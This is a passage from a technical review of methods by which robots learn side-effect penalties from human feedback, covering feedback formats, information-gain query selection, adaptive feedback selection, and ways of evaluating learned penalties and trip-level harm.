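- For comparisons, they watched two simulated actions and picked the safer one.
- For corrections, they watched a simulated action and, if it looked unsafe, moved the real arm to show a safe alternative.
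- For demonstrations, the arm moved to a position and they guided it through a safe action.

Participants rated the workload of each format on a seven-point scale. Approvals averaged 2.11 and demonstrations 2.62, the only significant difference between any two formats (p = 0.026). Both averages are low, but participants had answered only four practice questions in each format, so the ratings don't show how tired they would be after several hundred.

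Demonstrations did not justify this extra effort. Demo-action mismatch labels only the robot's own action, and a yes-or-no question about that action would have produced the same kind of label with less work and fewer false penalties. A complete demonstration from start to goal may be more useful if the robot uses constraint inference.

Corrections take more effort the more often the robot acts unsafely. If one action in ten is unsafe, the person moves the arm 40 times to give 40 demonstrations, but only about four times when correcting the robot over 40 actions, though they still have to watch all 40. Corrections should therefore take less physical work as the robot improves, but the person may also find it harder to stay alert.

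### Comparisons on whole rewards

Two broader studies compare feedback formats for learning a whole reward rather than just a side-effect penalty, so the feedback has to teach the agent its task as well as what to avoid. A format that does well in these studies may be less useful to a robot that already knows its task.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six formats in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and road traffic. The formats were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of two descriptions. A description gives the average reward for a group of similar states and actions. In a household, for example, it could be a score for pushing boxes over wool in general. For each format, the researchers used 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps or 10,000 descriptions.

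Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Ordinary comparisons are the standard choice but had no general advantage. However, a program calculated the description scores from the true reward, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. Like random query in the 2022 study, descriptions did well partly because they provided numbers that people may be unable to give.

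As Metz and colleagues added noise to the feedback, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost accuracy faster than those learned from descriptions. Human ratings can be noisy in this way. In the 2026 study *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards, but agents trained on their ratings performed only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

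The accuracy of a learned reward did not reliably predict how well an agent performed. A simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated poorly with the true ones, while a four-legged robot performed below expert level with rewards that correlated well. Overall accuracy could mislead even more for a side-effect penalty. If one state in 150 is harmful, a penalty of zero everywhere is correct in 99.3% of states but does nothing to protect the rug.

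Metz and colleagues also found that combining formats could help or hurt. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single format for one running robot, but did no better than the average single format for a two-legged walker. In a preliminary test, every pair that excluded corrections did better than either of its formats alone, while combinations that included corrections tended to do worse. *Adaptive querying* found the opposite for side effects. Corrections in the Metz study came from an expert program and showed how to earn more reward, whereas corrections in the side-effect studies identify harmful actions.

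The second study, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, assumes a teacher who never makes mistakes. Each answer rules out some possible rewards, and the researchers measure how many remain. On a small grid, with one to 20 answers, demonstrations ruled out the most, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. Comparisons had nearly caught up with demonstrations by 15 to 20 answers, while corrections and stops levelled off. With unlimited answers, comparisons ruled out the most.

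An example with a rug shows why the order changes. Suppose seven routes are equally long, and only one stays on bare floor. A perfect demonstrator takes that route, which shows that it is at least as good as the other six, while a single comparison covers only two routes. But repeating the demonstration won't show whether the rug is worse than the doormat.

Comparisons can show how much worse one side effect is than another. If a person prefers crossing three doormat cells to crossing two rug cells, a rug cell must be more than 1.5 times as bad as a doormat cell. If they also prefer crossing one rug cell to crossing three doormat cells, a rug cell must be less than three times as bad. Further comparisons can narrow the range. For a robot that already knows its task, this information about severity may be more useful than the quick start that demonstrations provide.

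Stops reveal less than comparisons because each one only weighs halting against continuing on the same route, so it gives no information about surfaces the route never reaches. But stops did better than random comparisons in a grid world with lava, where the teacher stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, while two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in whether they touched it. The same could happen with a small rug, so the advantage of comparisons depends on choosing useful pairs of routes.

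The researchers also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough. For example, feedback in a room without cork tiles can't convey how bad it is to push a box over cork. An algorithm that chose the environments needed an average of 4.9 to teach with demonstrations and 8.9 with stops. The main limitation of these results is that they assume a perfect teacher. When answers are noisy, a comparison can be more informative than a demonstration, even on a small budget.

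### The formats side by side

The table lists the errors typical of each format when the robot uses the simple labelling rules. The two numbers under "Effort" are the workload ratings from the robot-arm study. The other entries in that column are rough estimates based on what the person has to do.

| Format | What the person does | Effort | Coverage | Severity information | Typical false penalty | Typical missed harm |
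|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | says yes or no to an action | low per answer (2.11), but needs many | wherever the robot asks | none beyond a strict or lenient threshold | a harmless push towards a rug | mild harm, if the person is lenient |
| Severity label | marks an action as causing no, mild or severe harm | slightly more than approval | wherever the robot asks | mild or severe | a harmless action that the person judges by what may follow | rare harm that random questions miss |
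| Correction | watches and replaces bad actions | constant attention, occasional guidance | the robot's route | none, unless the person adds a label | safe alternatives that the person didn't choose | harm that the person tolerates or overlooks |
| Stop | watches and halts the robot | constant attention, little skill | the robot's route up to the stop | some, if stopping means losing the delivery | bare floor just beyond the rug, after a late stop | harm on routes the robot hasn't tried |
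| Demonstration | performs the task or one safe action | highest rating measured (2.62) | the person's route | none | an equally safe action that the person didn't choose | surfaces that the person always avoids |
| Comparison | picks the better of two actions or routes | two options to judge each time | the options shown | order, but not size | the losing option when both are harmless | the winning option when both do harm |
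| Rating | scores an action or route | needs a consistent scale | the behaviour shown | yes, on a personal scale | acceptable behaviour, after the person's standards rise | brief harm on an otherwise good trip |
| State label | marks or scores a situation | low if one label covers many states | real or imagined states | only if the person gives a score | safe states that look the same to the robot as harmful ones | effects that an imagined scene leaves out |
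| Whole-trip verdict | says whether anything went wrong | low per trip, but the person must watch it all | trips the robot has made | none | harmless steps on a bad trip | brief harm that the person overlooks |

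## Choosing which format to ask for, and when to stop asking

A robot with a limited query budget should ask questions from which it can learn a lot about the penalty, but which take a person little effort to answer. Expected information gain is the usual measure of how much the robot can learn from a question.

### Information gain and its cost

Suppose a robot doesn't know how harmful it is to push a box over cork tiles. It gives a probability of 1/2 to no harm, 1/4 to mild harm and 1/4 to severe harm. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

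H = −Σ p log₂ p = 1.5 bits,

where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

A strict approval reduces the uncertainty from 1.5 bits to an average of 0.5 bits, a gain of 1 bit. Half the time the person says yes and no uncertainty remains. The other half they say no, which leaves 1 bit because mild and severe harm are equally likely. A severity label removes all 1.5 bits.

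Suppose an approval takes the person four seconds and a severity label seven. The table shows three ways of allowing for that cost.

| | Strict approval | Severity label |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| Gain per second | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Gain minus cost, at 0.1 bits per second | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gain divided by the natural logarithm of the cost | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The approval is better only in gain per second, and choosing by that measure leads to the slower plan here. A robot that starts with an approval must also ask for a severity label half the time, so it needs 4 + 7/2 = 7.5 seconds on average to learn the penalty for cork. Asking for the label immediately takes 7 seconds. A robot could avoid this by planning several questions ahead, but Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that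 finding the best sequence is NP-hard in general, so they choose one question at a time.

The best format also depends on what the robot already knows. Once the person has said no to cork, asking for strict approval a second time gives the robot no information, while asking for a severity label still gives it 1 bit.

To allow for human error, it helps to write the same quantity another way:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true penalty).

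The first term is how uncertain the robot is about what the person will say. The second is how uncertain the answer would still be if the robot knew the penalty, which depends on the person's reliability in that format. If people give the wrong yes-or-no answer 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits, and the gain from the approval falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

This form also shows why a question can be useless even when its answer is hard to predict. If two routes cross the same cork tiles, the robot can't predict which one the person will choose, but the person can only guess, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Bıyık and colleagues prove that an earlier method, volume removal, gives such a question the best possible score. In their user studies, 15 people judged simulated driving and object tossing, and 12 judged a real robot arm. Participants found questions chosen by information gain significantly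 easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal.

### Three simple rules

The simplest rule is to always ask for the format that takes the person the least effort. This works if those answers contain what the robot needs, but strict approvals can't show whether cork is worse than a doormat, however many the robot collects.

Another rule is to use the format that the person is most likely to answer. If the person ignores half of all requests for severity labels, the expected gain from a request about cork falls from 1.5 bits to 0.75. But a high response rate is not enough, because people can approve permission prompts out of habit.

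A third rule is to start with demonstrations and then switch to comparisons, as Bıyık and colleagues do in a method called DemPref. The demonstrations give the robot a rough estimate of the reward, and it then chooses comparisons to settle what is still unclear. The robot can't choose which uncertainty a demonstration will address, but seeing a demonstration first helps it choose better comparisons.

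Bıyık and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem: if the robot will receive both kinds of feedback, putting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The proof works for a single comparison. For a series, it requires that comparisons chosen one at a time after the demonstration be at least as informative as any other series, which the researchers acknowledge elsewhere is not guaranteed.

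In their simulations, starting with demonstrations was consistently better, but only by a small margin. Having a demonstration at all mattered more. With one demonstration, the robot learned as much from 10 comparisons as from 20 to 35 without one. But on a simulated robot arm, which is hard to steer well, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one.

Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the mixed system, although they didn't rate it as easier to use. One complaint was that the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison.

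The theorem shows only that a demonstration should come first if the robot is going to get one anyway, not that it is worth the effort. Ghosal and colleagues' results favour comparisons when demonstrators are unreliable.

### Scoring every format on one scale

A robot can calculate which format would teach it most instead of following a fixed order. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, do this for demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no judgements of whole routes. Before each question, the robot:

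1. samples a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, and a set of random routes from its current position
2. lists the questions it could ask in each format and the answers a person could give
3. calculates how likely each answer is under each reward function, using the same model of noisy choice as Jeon and colleagues
4. finds the question with the highest expected information gain in each format
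5. divides each of these gains by the logarithm of the format's cost, and asks the question with the highest result.

The formats differ in how many questions and answers they allow. A request for a demonstration is a single question with every route as a possible answer, while a comparison can use any pair of routes but has only two answers. The gain for any of them is

(1/M) Σ P(c | w) log [P(c | w) / P̄(c)], summing over all answers c and all M sampled reward functions w.

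Here P̄(c) is the average probability of answer c across the samples. In the cork example, suppose two of the robot's four samples treat cork as harmless, one as mildly harmful and one as severely harmful. With strict approval, "yes" has probability 1 under the first two and 0 under the others, so its average is 1/2. "Yes" therefore contributes (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 bits. "No" contributes the same, for a total of 1 bit, as before.

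When all formats had equal costs, the robot asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons in three of four simulated tasks, so the calculation largely reproduced DemPref's order. In the fourth task, which didn't allow demonstrations, the robot asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and then for comparisons. When Fitzgerald and colleagues set costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no answer, the robot asked more yes-or-no questions.

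INQUIRE learned better than DemPref or any single format when averaged over the tasks. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same position, because a second demonstration from there would be almost identical to the first.

Dividing by the logarithm of the cost makes the choice of format depend on the unit of cost. With the costs above, a demonstration costs four times as much as a yes-or-no answer but needs only 1.9 times the information to be chosen. With the same costs in units a hundred times smaller, 2,000 and 500, it would need only 1.2 times the information. A cost of 1 would also mean dividing by zero. Dividing by the cost itself avoids both problems.

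Another flaw in the published formula for corrections is that it compares each possible correction only with the robot's own route, so the probabilities don't add up to 1. If 100 possible corrections are all as good as the robot's route, each has a probability of 0.5 and the total is 50. Unless the software rescales the probabilities, corrections can look more informative than they are.

The simulated teachers always gave the best available answer, and INQUIRE used the same high rationality coefficient, 20, for every format. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest using a separate coefficient for each format in future work. They also assume that the robot can't choose where to ask from, which is a serious restriction when the robot is far from the rug.

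A follow-up, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023), gives less support for mixing formats. It simulated a robot learning to arrange pizza toppings, with nine pairings of how the teacher and the robot represented preferences. After 20 questions, demonstrations alone matched or beat active selection in eight of the nine. The teacher gave near-perfect demonstrations and the robot ignored the effort they took, which favoured demonstrations. Callaghan also had 11 people teach robots that chose their own formats, but that study had no single-format robot for comparison.

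### Adaptive feedback selection

INQUIRE learns a whole reward. Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues designed a method specifically for side-effect penalties in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, and it chooses where to ask as well as how. They call it adaptive feedback selection. It repeats these steps:

1. Group states with similar features into clusters, such as "box on bare floor", "box on doormat" and "box on rug".
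2. Give every cluster the same weight at first. In later rounds, give more weight to clusters where the person's latest answers differed most from what the robot had predicted.
3. Sample a batch of "critical states", mostly from the clusters with the highest weights but with at least one from each. For a batch of ten and weights of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, this means seven, two and one.
4. Choose one format for the whole batch by calculating a score for each.
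5. Ask the questions. If the person answers, convert the answers to labels of no, mild or severe harm, and retrain the random forest on all the labels.
6. Measure how far the new predictions still are from the labels, and record the result for that format.
7. Subtract the cost of the format from the query budget, whether or not the person answered.

The robot stops asking when the budget runs out or when its predictions are close enough to the labels. The idea behind steps 2 and 3 is sound for small rugs. Once an answer shows that the robot was wrong about one rug cell, it asks more about rugs and less about bare floor.

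The score in step 4 is

ψ / (V × C) + √(ln t / (n + ε)).

For each format, ψ is the probability that the person answers, C is the cost, V is the result most recently recorded in step 6, and n is the number of times the person has answered in that format. The variable t is the current round number. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for formats the robot has rarely used, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero in that term.

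### Measuring past error

Steps 2 and 6 both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), summing over no, mild and severe harm.

Here p is the share of a state's actions with each label, and q is the share that the robot predicts will have that label. In an example from Anand and colleagues, the robot had predicted that all four actions in a state were safe, so q = (1, 0, 0). The person disapproves of one, which the robot records as severe, so p = (0.75, 0, 0.25). The last term is then 0.25 × ln(0.25/0), which is infinite.

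An infinite divergence can't be turned into a cluster weight, and it occurs whenever the robot finds a kind of harm that it had not predicted at all. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count. Adding 0.1 turns the predicted counts of 4, 0 and 0 into 4.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the labelled counts of 3, 0 and 1 into 3.1, 0.1 and 1.1. Both sets total 4.3, so

D = (3.1/4.3) ln(3.1/4.1) + (1.1/4.3) ln(1.1/0.1) ≈ −0.20 + 0.61 = 0.41.

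The published formulas don't include smoothing, and the amount of smoothing matters. In the table, the robot missed the only harmful action in cluster A, as above. In cluster B, it predicted that one of the four actions was severely harmful, when two were.

| Added to each count | Divergence in A | Divergence in B | A's share of the combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | infinite | 0.14 | undefined |
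| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 58% |

A designer who wants the robot to investigate unexpected harm should therefore add only a little.

The divergence also ignores which action has which label. Suppose the robot predicts that only pushing east is severely harmful, but the person has said that only pushing north is. Both label distributions are (0.75, 0, 0.25), so the divergence is zero even though the robot is wrong about both actions. Calculating a divergence for each action and averaging the results would fix this.

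### Why information gain belongs on top

Anand and colleagues describe V as the information gain of a format and say that the robot chooses the format that maximises it. But the robot calculates V after retraining, from the labels and the new predictions, so V measures the remaining error rather than what the robot has learned. V is also in the denominator, so a larger V lowers the score. The preprint and the journal version have the same formula.

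Suppose the person answers requests in two formats equally often (ψ = 0.8), both formats cost 2, and V is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Ignoring the exploration bonus, their scores are 0.8/(0.1 × 2) = 4 and 0.8/(0.4 × 2) = 1, so the robot chooses the first. If V were the information gain, the robot would be choosing the less informative format.

The denominator makes more sense if V is the remaining error, since the robot then prefers formats whose answers its forest has learned to reproduce. But a small remaining error doesn't mean that the answers were useful. Consider two cases:

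- The robot predicted that every action was safe, the person marked one as severe, and the retrained forest now predicts this correctly.
- The robot predicted that every action was safe, and the person agreed.

V is zero in both cases, although the robot learned something important in the first and little or nothing in the second. V can also be small when the labels are wrong. If a lenient person approves every push over the doormat, the forest will learn to reproduce those approvals perfectly.

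Information gain should measure a change in belief. In deriving INQUIRE's formula, Callaghan shows that the expected gain equals the expected divergence of the beliefs after an answer from the beliefs before it. An equivalent for the random forest would be the drop in error caused by retraining:

G = D(labels‖old predictions) − D(labels‖new predictions).

With smoothing of 0.1, G is 0.41 in the first case and 0 in the second. G belongs in the numerator, as ψG/C, so that a format scores higher if people answer it more often, if it teaches the robot more, and if its cost is lower. Wrong labels would still count as knowledge in G, and G is based on past answers, which may be a poor guide once the robot has learned the easy part.

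The published score also starts with a division by zero, because the algorithm initially sets V to 0 for every format and the formula avoids dividing by zero only in the exploration bonus. Setting a minimum of 0.01 for V would make the robot try each format early on. However, if a format's V later fell to that minimum, its score would be at least 40 with ψ = 0.8 and C = 2. After 100 rounds, the exploration bonus for a format used once is only about 2.1, so the robot might never return to a format with an ordinary V.

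Anyone reimplementing the method would need to check how the software handles these cases, because the experiments can't have followed the printed formula exactly.

### Results in simulation

Anand and colleagues compared adaptive selection with four alternatives: asking for the lowest-cost format, asking for the format most likely to be answered, choosing states at random, and using the β-based method of Ghosal and colleagues. They used the city, vase and box-pushing tasks from their work on single formats and pairs of formats. Adaptive selection had average penalties similar to or lower than those of all the alternatives.

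The lower penalties came with worse task performance. The table gives the average cost of completing each task with a query budget of 400. "No learning" is the primary policy, and "full knowledge" is a robot that had the true penalties from the start.

| Task | No learning | β-based method | Adaptive selection | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 36.1 | 40.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| Vases | 36.0 | 37.4 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
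| Box pushing | 39.8 | 42.2 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

In the city, the cost was 79% higher than without learning and 26% higher than with full knowledge, so it is hard to accept the researchers' conclusion that their method doesn't substantially affect task performance. The robot probably traveled some of the extra distance to avoid places it misclassified as harmful. It added the task reward and the penalty with equal weights, so no slack limited the delay.

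These tasks were also easy to divide into clusters. In the city, the learned penalty depended on only three combinations of features (concrete, dry grass and wet grass), so three correct severity labels could in principle have been enough. In the preprint's tests, more clusters generally helped, up to the number of distinct combinations. A home could have hundreds of combinations, and the method would have to find useful clusters before learning which features mattered.

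### The study with 30 people

In the robot-arm study, each of the 30 participants trained the arm in four ways. The arm delivered a plush toy and a rigid box across a table with fragile and sturdy obstacles. Hitting a fragile obstacle with the box counted as severe harm, and hitting one with the toy counted as mild harm. Before training, participants practised each format and rated how likely they were to answer in it and how much effort it took. These ratings supplied ψ and C.

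The table gives the averages, with standard errors in brackets for the penalty. Workload is measured on a seven-point scale and competence on a nine-point scale.

| Method | Penalty | Workload | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| β-based method | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Demonstrations only, adaptive states | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 | 5.88 |
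| Adaptive format, random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 | 5.88 |

Anand and colleagues report no significance test for the penalties, but the standard errors allow a rough check. The β-based method had the same penalty for every participant, so the standard error of its difference from adaptive selection is the same as adaptive selection's own, 1.21. The difference is 1.17, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.34). The other two differences are much larger and are probably real. Each is at least 2.7 standard errors, however strongly a participant's results were correlated between methods.

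Adaptive selection was also less predictable than the β-based method. Its standard error implies a standard deviation of about 6.6. Since penalties averaged 3.83 and were never negative, a spread that large means at least one of the 30 trained robots must have had a penalty above 10. A user might prefer a robot that always causes one mild side effect to one that usually causes none but occasionally causes much worse ones.

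Workload differed significantly across the four methods (p = 0.014). The only significant pairwise difference reported was that random states required less effort than the β-based method (p = 0.033). The study therefore doesn't show that adaptive selection reduced workload compared with any alternative, although the researchers count this hypothesis as supported.

The evidence on competence is stronger. Participants rated adaptive selection significantly higher than random states (p = 0.002) and demonstrations only (p < 0.001), but its lead over the β-based method was not significant. On a seven-point scale, they gave it 3.14 for asking about the states they considered important and 3.79 for matching their preferred formats, both below the midpoint of 4. Its scores on these two items did not differ significantly from those of the other methods.

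The large difference from asking in random states is good evidence that it matters where the robot asks. The evidence for changing formats is weaker, because the only fixed format in the study was demonstrations. A robot that used only corrections, the best single format in simulation, might have done as well as the adaptive one.

### Accurate answers, known costs and discrete states

Anand and colleagues assume that feedback is immediate and accurate whenever a person gives it. Their simulated people chose randomly among the safe actions, favoring better ones, and never chose an unsafe action. The simulations therefore don't show what happens when people overlook harm.

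The published score could make this problem worse. Someone who approves everything out of habit answers nearly every request (high ψ), with little effort (low C), and gives very predictable labels (low V). The score is therefore highest for the format in which the person is least attentive. The robot could use planted errors to estimate accuracy in each format, then lower the gain it expects from careless answers.

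The robot also has to know ψ and C in advance, and both stay fixed. But a person may be willing to correct a robot near a vase and not on bare floor, or may stop answering after an hour. The researchers note that ψ could depend on the state but would then be hard to estimate.

The effort of giving feedback also varies between tasks and interfaces. In *Adaptive querying*, comparisons and demonstrations did not differ significantly in workload. But in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations in which people moved the robot by hand (p = 0.002), with no evidence that comparisons took more mental effort. A designer therefore can't assume that effort measured on one robot applies to another. It is better to collect ratings in a short practice session, like the one in the arm study, and again later to check for fatigue.

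Finally, the method works with discrete states and actions. For an arm that moves continuously, the robot would have to group infinitely many positions into states and then estimate divergences over a high-dimensional space. Anand and colleagues leave this to future work. They point out that people find it easier to judge whole trajectories in such settings, but their method needs feedback on individual states.

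### Deciding when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues' robot stops asking when even its best question has an expected information gain below the minimum set for that question. In the cork example, after the person has said no to a push over cork, a severity label has a gain of 1 bit and takes seven seconds. If the minimum is 0.1 bits per second of the person's time, the robot should ask, because the minimum for the label is only 0.7 bits. At 0.15 bits per second the minimum is 1.05 bits, so it should stop. The rule worked well in simulation, but the researchers had first tuned the scale of the minimums on 100 simulated users, so someone using it has to decide how many seconds of a person's time a bit is worth.

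Adaptive selection stops when the divergence between labels and predictions is below a threshold in every state. In the three simulated tasks, it used less than the full budget of 400 and led to comparable penalties. The paper's text describes continuing only while budget remains and at least one divergence is above the threshold, but the printed algorithm mistakenly continues while budget remains or every divergence is below the threshold.

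A small divergence shows that the forest agrees with the labels, but the robot may still not know the penalty. In the preprint, both the labels and the predictions start as "safe" everywhere, so a robot that stops when the divergence falls below a threshold would stop before asking anything. The journal version starts with random labels, which makes an immediate stop unlikely. But in any state the robot hasn't asked about, the divergence measures agreement with those random labels. It would be safer to apply the threshold only to labels from people, and to require a minimum number of them in each cluster.

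Neither rule depends on whether the answer would change what the robot does. A robot that plans with slack could use the idea behind IDRL and stop asking when no answer could change its choice among the permitted routes. For example, if a clean detour fits within its slack, the robot would take the detour whatever the severity label for cork, even though asking for that label could still have a gain of 1 bit.

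## Checking the penalty and finding the effects it cannot represent

Once a robot has stopped asking questions, the designer has to decide whether its penalty is good enough to use. Agreement with the training labels isn't enough, so the designer needs to check the penalty against labels held out from the random forest's training, and then run some trips with the new policy.

### Counting missed harms and false alarms

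Suppose a person labels 1,000 state-action pairs that played no part in training. The table compares the person's labels with the forest's predictions.

| Person's label | Predicted none | Predicted mild | Predicted severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 925 | 10 | 5 | 940 |
| Mild | 18 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Severe | 14 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

The forest classifies 950 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 95%. But it correctly identifies only five of the 20 severe harms and predicts that 14 are harmless. A forest that predicted "none" every time would have an accuracy of 94%. The designer should therefore report the share of missed harms separately for each severity (75% of severe harms and 50% of mild ones), along with the share of harmless actions that set off a false alarm (1.6%).

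Average error has the same weakness. Saisubramanian and colleagues chose the random forest settings with the lowest mean squared error in three-fold cross-validation, which trains on two thirds of the labels, tests on the remaining third and repeats this for each third. With penalties of 0, 5 and 10, the forest in the table has an error of 2.7, compared with 3.0 for a penalty of zero everywhere. A forest that caught all 60 harms but wrongly marked 31 harmless actions as severe would have an error of 3.1, so this measure would rank it below the zero penalty. Giving more weight to errors on harmful pairs would correct the ranking.

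Twenty severe examples are also too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Even if the forest had caught all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Labelling more random pairs is slow when only one in 50 is severe, so it makes sense to search for severe cases deliberately. Adding these cases doesn't distort the miss rate for severe harm as long as they are typical of severe cases, but it does distort overall accuracy.

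The designer should hold out whole trips or whole rooms for testing, because neighbouring steps of one trip are nearly identical and the test is too easy if some of them are in the training data. The planner selects routes with a low predicted penalty, so it tends to favour places where the forest has missed a harm. Error rates on random pairs can therefore understate the error on the route the robot will actually take. A person should check the planned route before the robot follows it.

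### Running the policy between two reference points

Saisubramanian and colleagues use three baselines, two of which can serve as reference points for a new policy. One is an agent that ignores side effects and follows the primary policy. The other, the Oracle, knows every side effect in advance. It avoids them all if it can, and otherwise chooses the least harmful action.

The Oracle is a fairer comparison if it has the same slack as the robot. In the example with a 10-move route over the rug and a 13-move detour, even a perfectly informed robot with a slack of two moves can take the detour on only two trips out of three.

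| Policy | Average penalty | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 15 | 10 |
| Learned penalty, slack of two | 7 | 12 |
| Knows all side effects, slack of two | 5 | 12 |
| Knows all side effects, no limit | 0 | 13 |

The learned penalty removes 8 of the 15 points, or 53%. Only 10 points were removable within the slack, so the robot achieved 80% of the possible reduction. More feedback could remove at most 2 of the remaining 7 points, which are due to errors in the penalty, because the other 5 are due to the slack.

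A person must assign these penalties by judging what happened on each trip, because scoring the trips with the learned penalty would hide its mistakes. The primary policy, which ignores side effects, isn't a true worst case. A robot trained on strict approvals may cross a wool rug to avoid a slightly longer stretch of doormat, and this can do more harm than the primary policy would.

The planner can calculate the new policy's expected task reward from its model to confirm that the task loss stays within the slack. Checking whether the model is right then takes many actual trips, because the limit applies to an average. With the mixture of 10-move and 13-move trips above, ten trips could easily average 12.5 moves by chance, but the same average over 100 trips would be strong evidence that the robot was exceeding its slack.

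### Harm that builds up over a trip

A penalty can pass all these tests and still miss harm that no single action causes. Suppose a robot has to carry four boxes across a room, one at a time, and a rug in its path survives two crossings but wears through on the third. Each detour around the rug adds three moves. A fixed penalty for each crossing discourages the first two as well, although they do no damage. An ordinary policy also picks the same action whenever the robot reaches the edge of the rug in the same state, so the robot either crosses every time and ruins the rug or always takes the detour and adds 12 moves. Crossing twice and then taking the detour twice would save the rug and add only six moves.

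To do that, the robot needs a memory. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, give it one in the form of a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. It moves between nodes as the trip goes on and predicts the severity of the harm at the end. For the delicate rug, it could look like this:

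| Node | What it records | Next node after a crossing | Prediction if the job ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no crossings | B | none |
| B | one crossing | C | none |
| C | two crossings | D | none |
| D | three or more crossings | D | severe |

The method has four steps:

1. A person labels whole trips as causing no, mild or severe harm.
2. A function supplied by the designer reduces each step to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the box is on the rug.
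3. The expectation-maximisation algorithm learns the controller. It estimates how likely the controller was to be in each node at each step, resets the transition probabilities to match those estimates, and repeats until the fit stops improving.
4. The planner treats each combination of a node and an ordinary state as a new state. It then solves a linear program that maximises task reward, subject to a slack for the whole task and a limit on how often each severity may occur.

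The designer has to know that rugs matter, because the facts in step 2 come from the designer, but no one has to specify that the third crossing is the one that matters. The controller also returns to its first node at the start of each job, so if the three crossings happen on three different days, it never counts past one unless the designer carries the node over from one job to the next.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 15-by-15 grids. In the box problem, dirtying up to 25% of the rug was mild and dirtying more was severe. In the driving problem, driving fast through puddles for more than 25% of the route was mild, and doing so near pedestrians was severe. They trained on 75 box trips and tested on 305 others. For driving, they trained on 300 trips and tested on 1,155 others. The table includes the F1 score for severe harm, which combines the share of severe trips that the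 controller identifies with the share of its severe predictions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The forest in the earlier table would score only 0.31, despite its 95% accuracy.

| Nodes | Box: accuracy | Box: F1, severe | Driving: accuracy | Driving: F1, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 0.45 | 67.0% | 0.67 |
| 7 | 86.0% | 0.76 | 89.3% | 0.87 |
| 8 | 91.4% | 0.83 | 92.8% | 0.91 |
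| 9 | 91.3% | 0.89 | 91.7% | 0.88 |

These scores are probably a little too high. The algorithm in Srivastava (2023), *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, a longer account of the work, trains each controller ten times from random starting points and keeps the version with the best accuracy on the test set. A third set of trips, used only once at the end, would have given a fairer estimate.

The plans did better than the predictions. The primary policy caused severe harm in 95% of box trips and all driving trips. With an eight-node controller and a slack of 20% or 25%, the robot caused no harm in 10,000 simulated box trips. With a slack of 15%, the planner found no solution, because the limit on harm was zero and the linear program could not relax it. With a seven-node controller, the car caused no harm at any of the three slack levels.

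The box result is weak evidence about counting, however. The robot could wrap the box in a protective sheet in five moves, which makes any number of crossings harmless, and it probably did so once the slack allowed it. A test without wrapping, with only enough slack for some of the detours, would show whether the controller's memory is accurate enough for planning.

The experiments also confirm the fault in state-by-state slack. In two tiny box problems, the slack was 5 and wrapping the box caused a loss of exactly 5. The agent always wrapped the box under the new method but never did under the older lexicographic method, even with perfect knowledge of the harm, because the older method's formula allowed a loss of only (1 − 0.99) × 5 = 0.05 in any one state.

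Later work replaces the nodes with neural networks. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) also uses labelled trips and reports good results in both discrete and continuous problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) uses a recurrent network, which updates a list of numbers summarising the trip so far. The policy receives this summary along with the current state. Without the summary, the agent could not fully comply with the safety rule, as the rug example would suggest. *TraCeS* (2026) splits a verdict on a trip into penalties for its steps. Networks can handle continuous movement and don't need a designer's list of yes-or-no facts, but they are harder for a person to read than a table of four nodes.

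### Harm that several robots cause together

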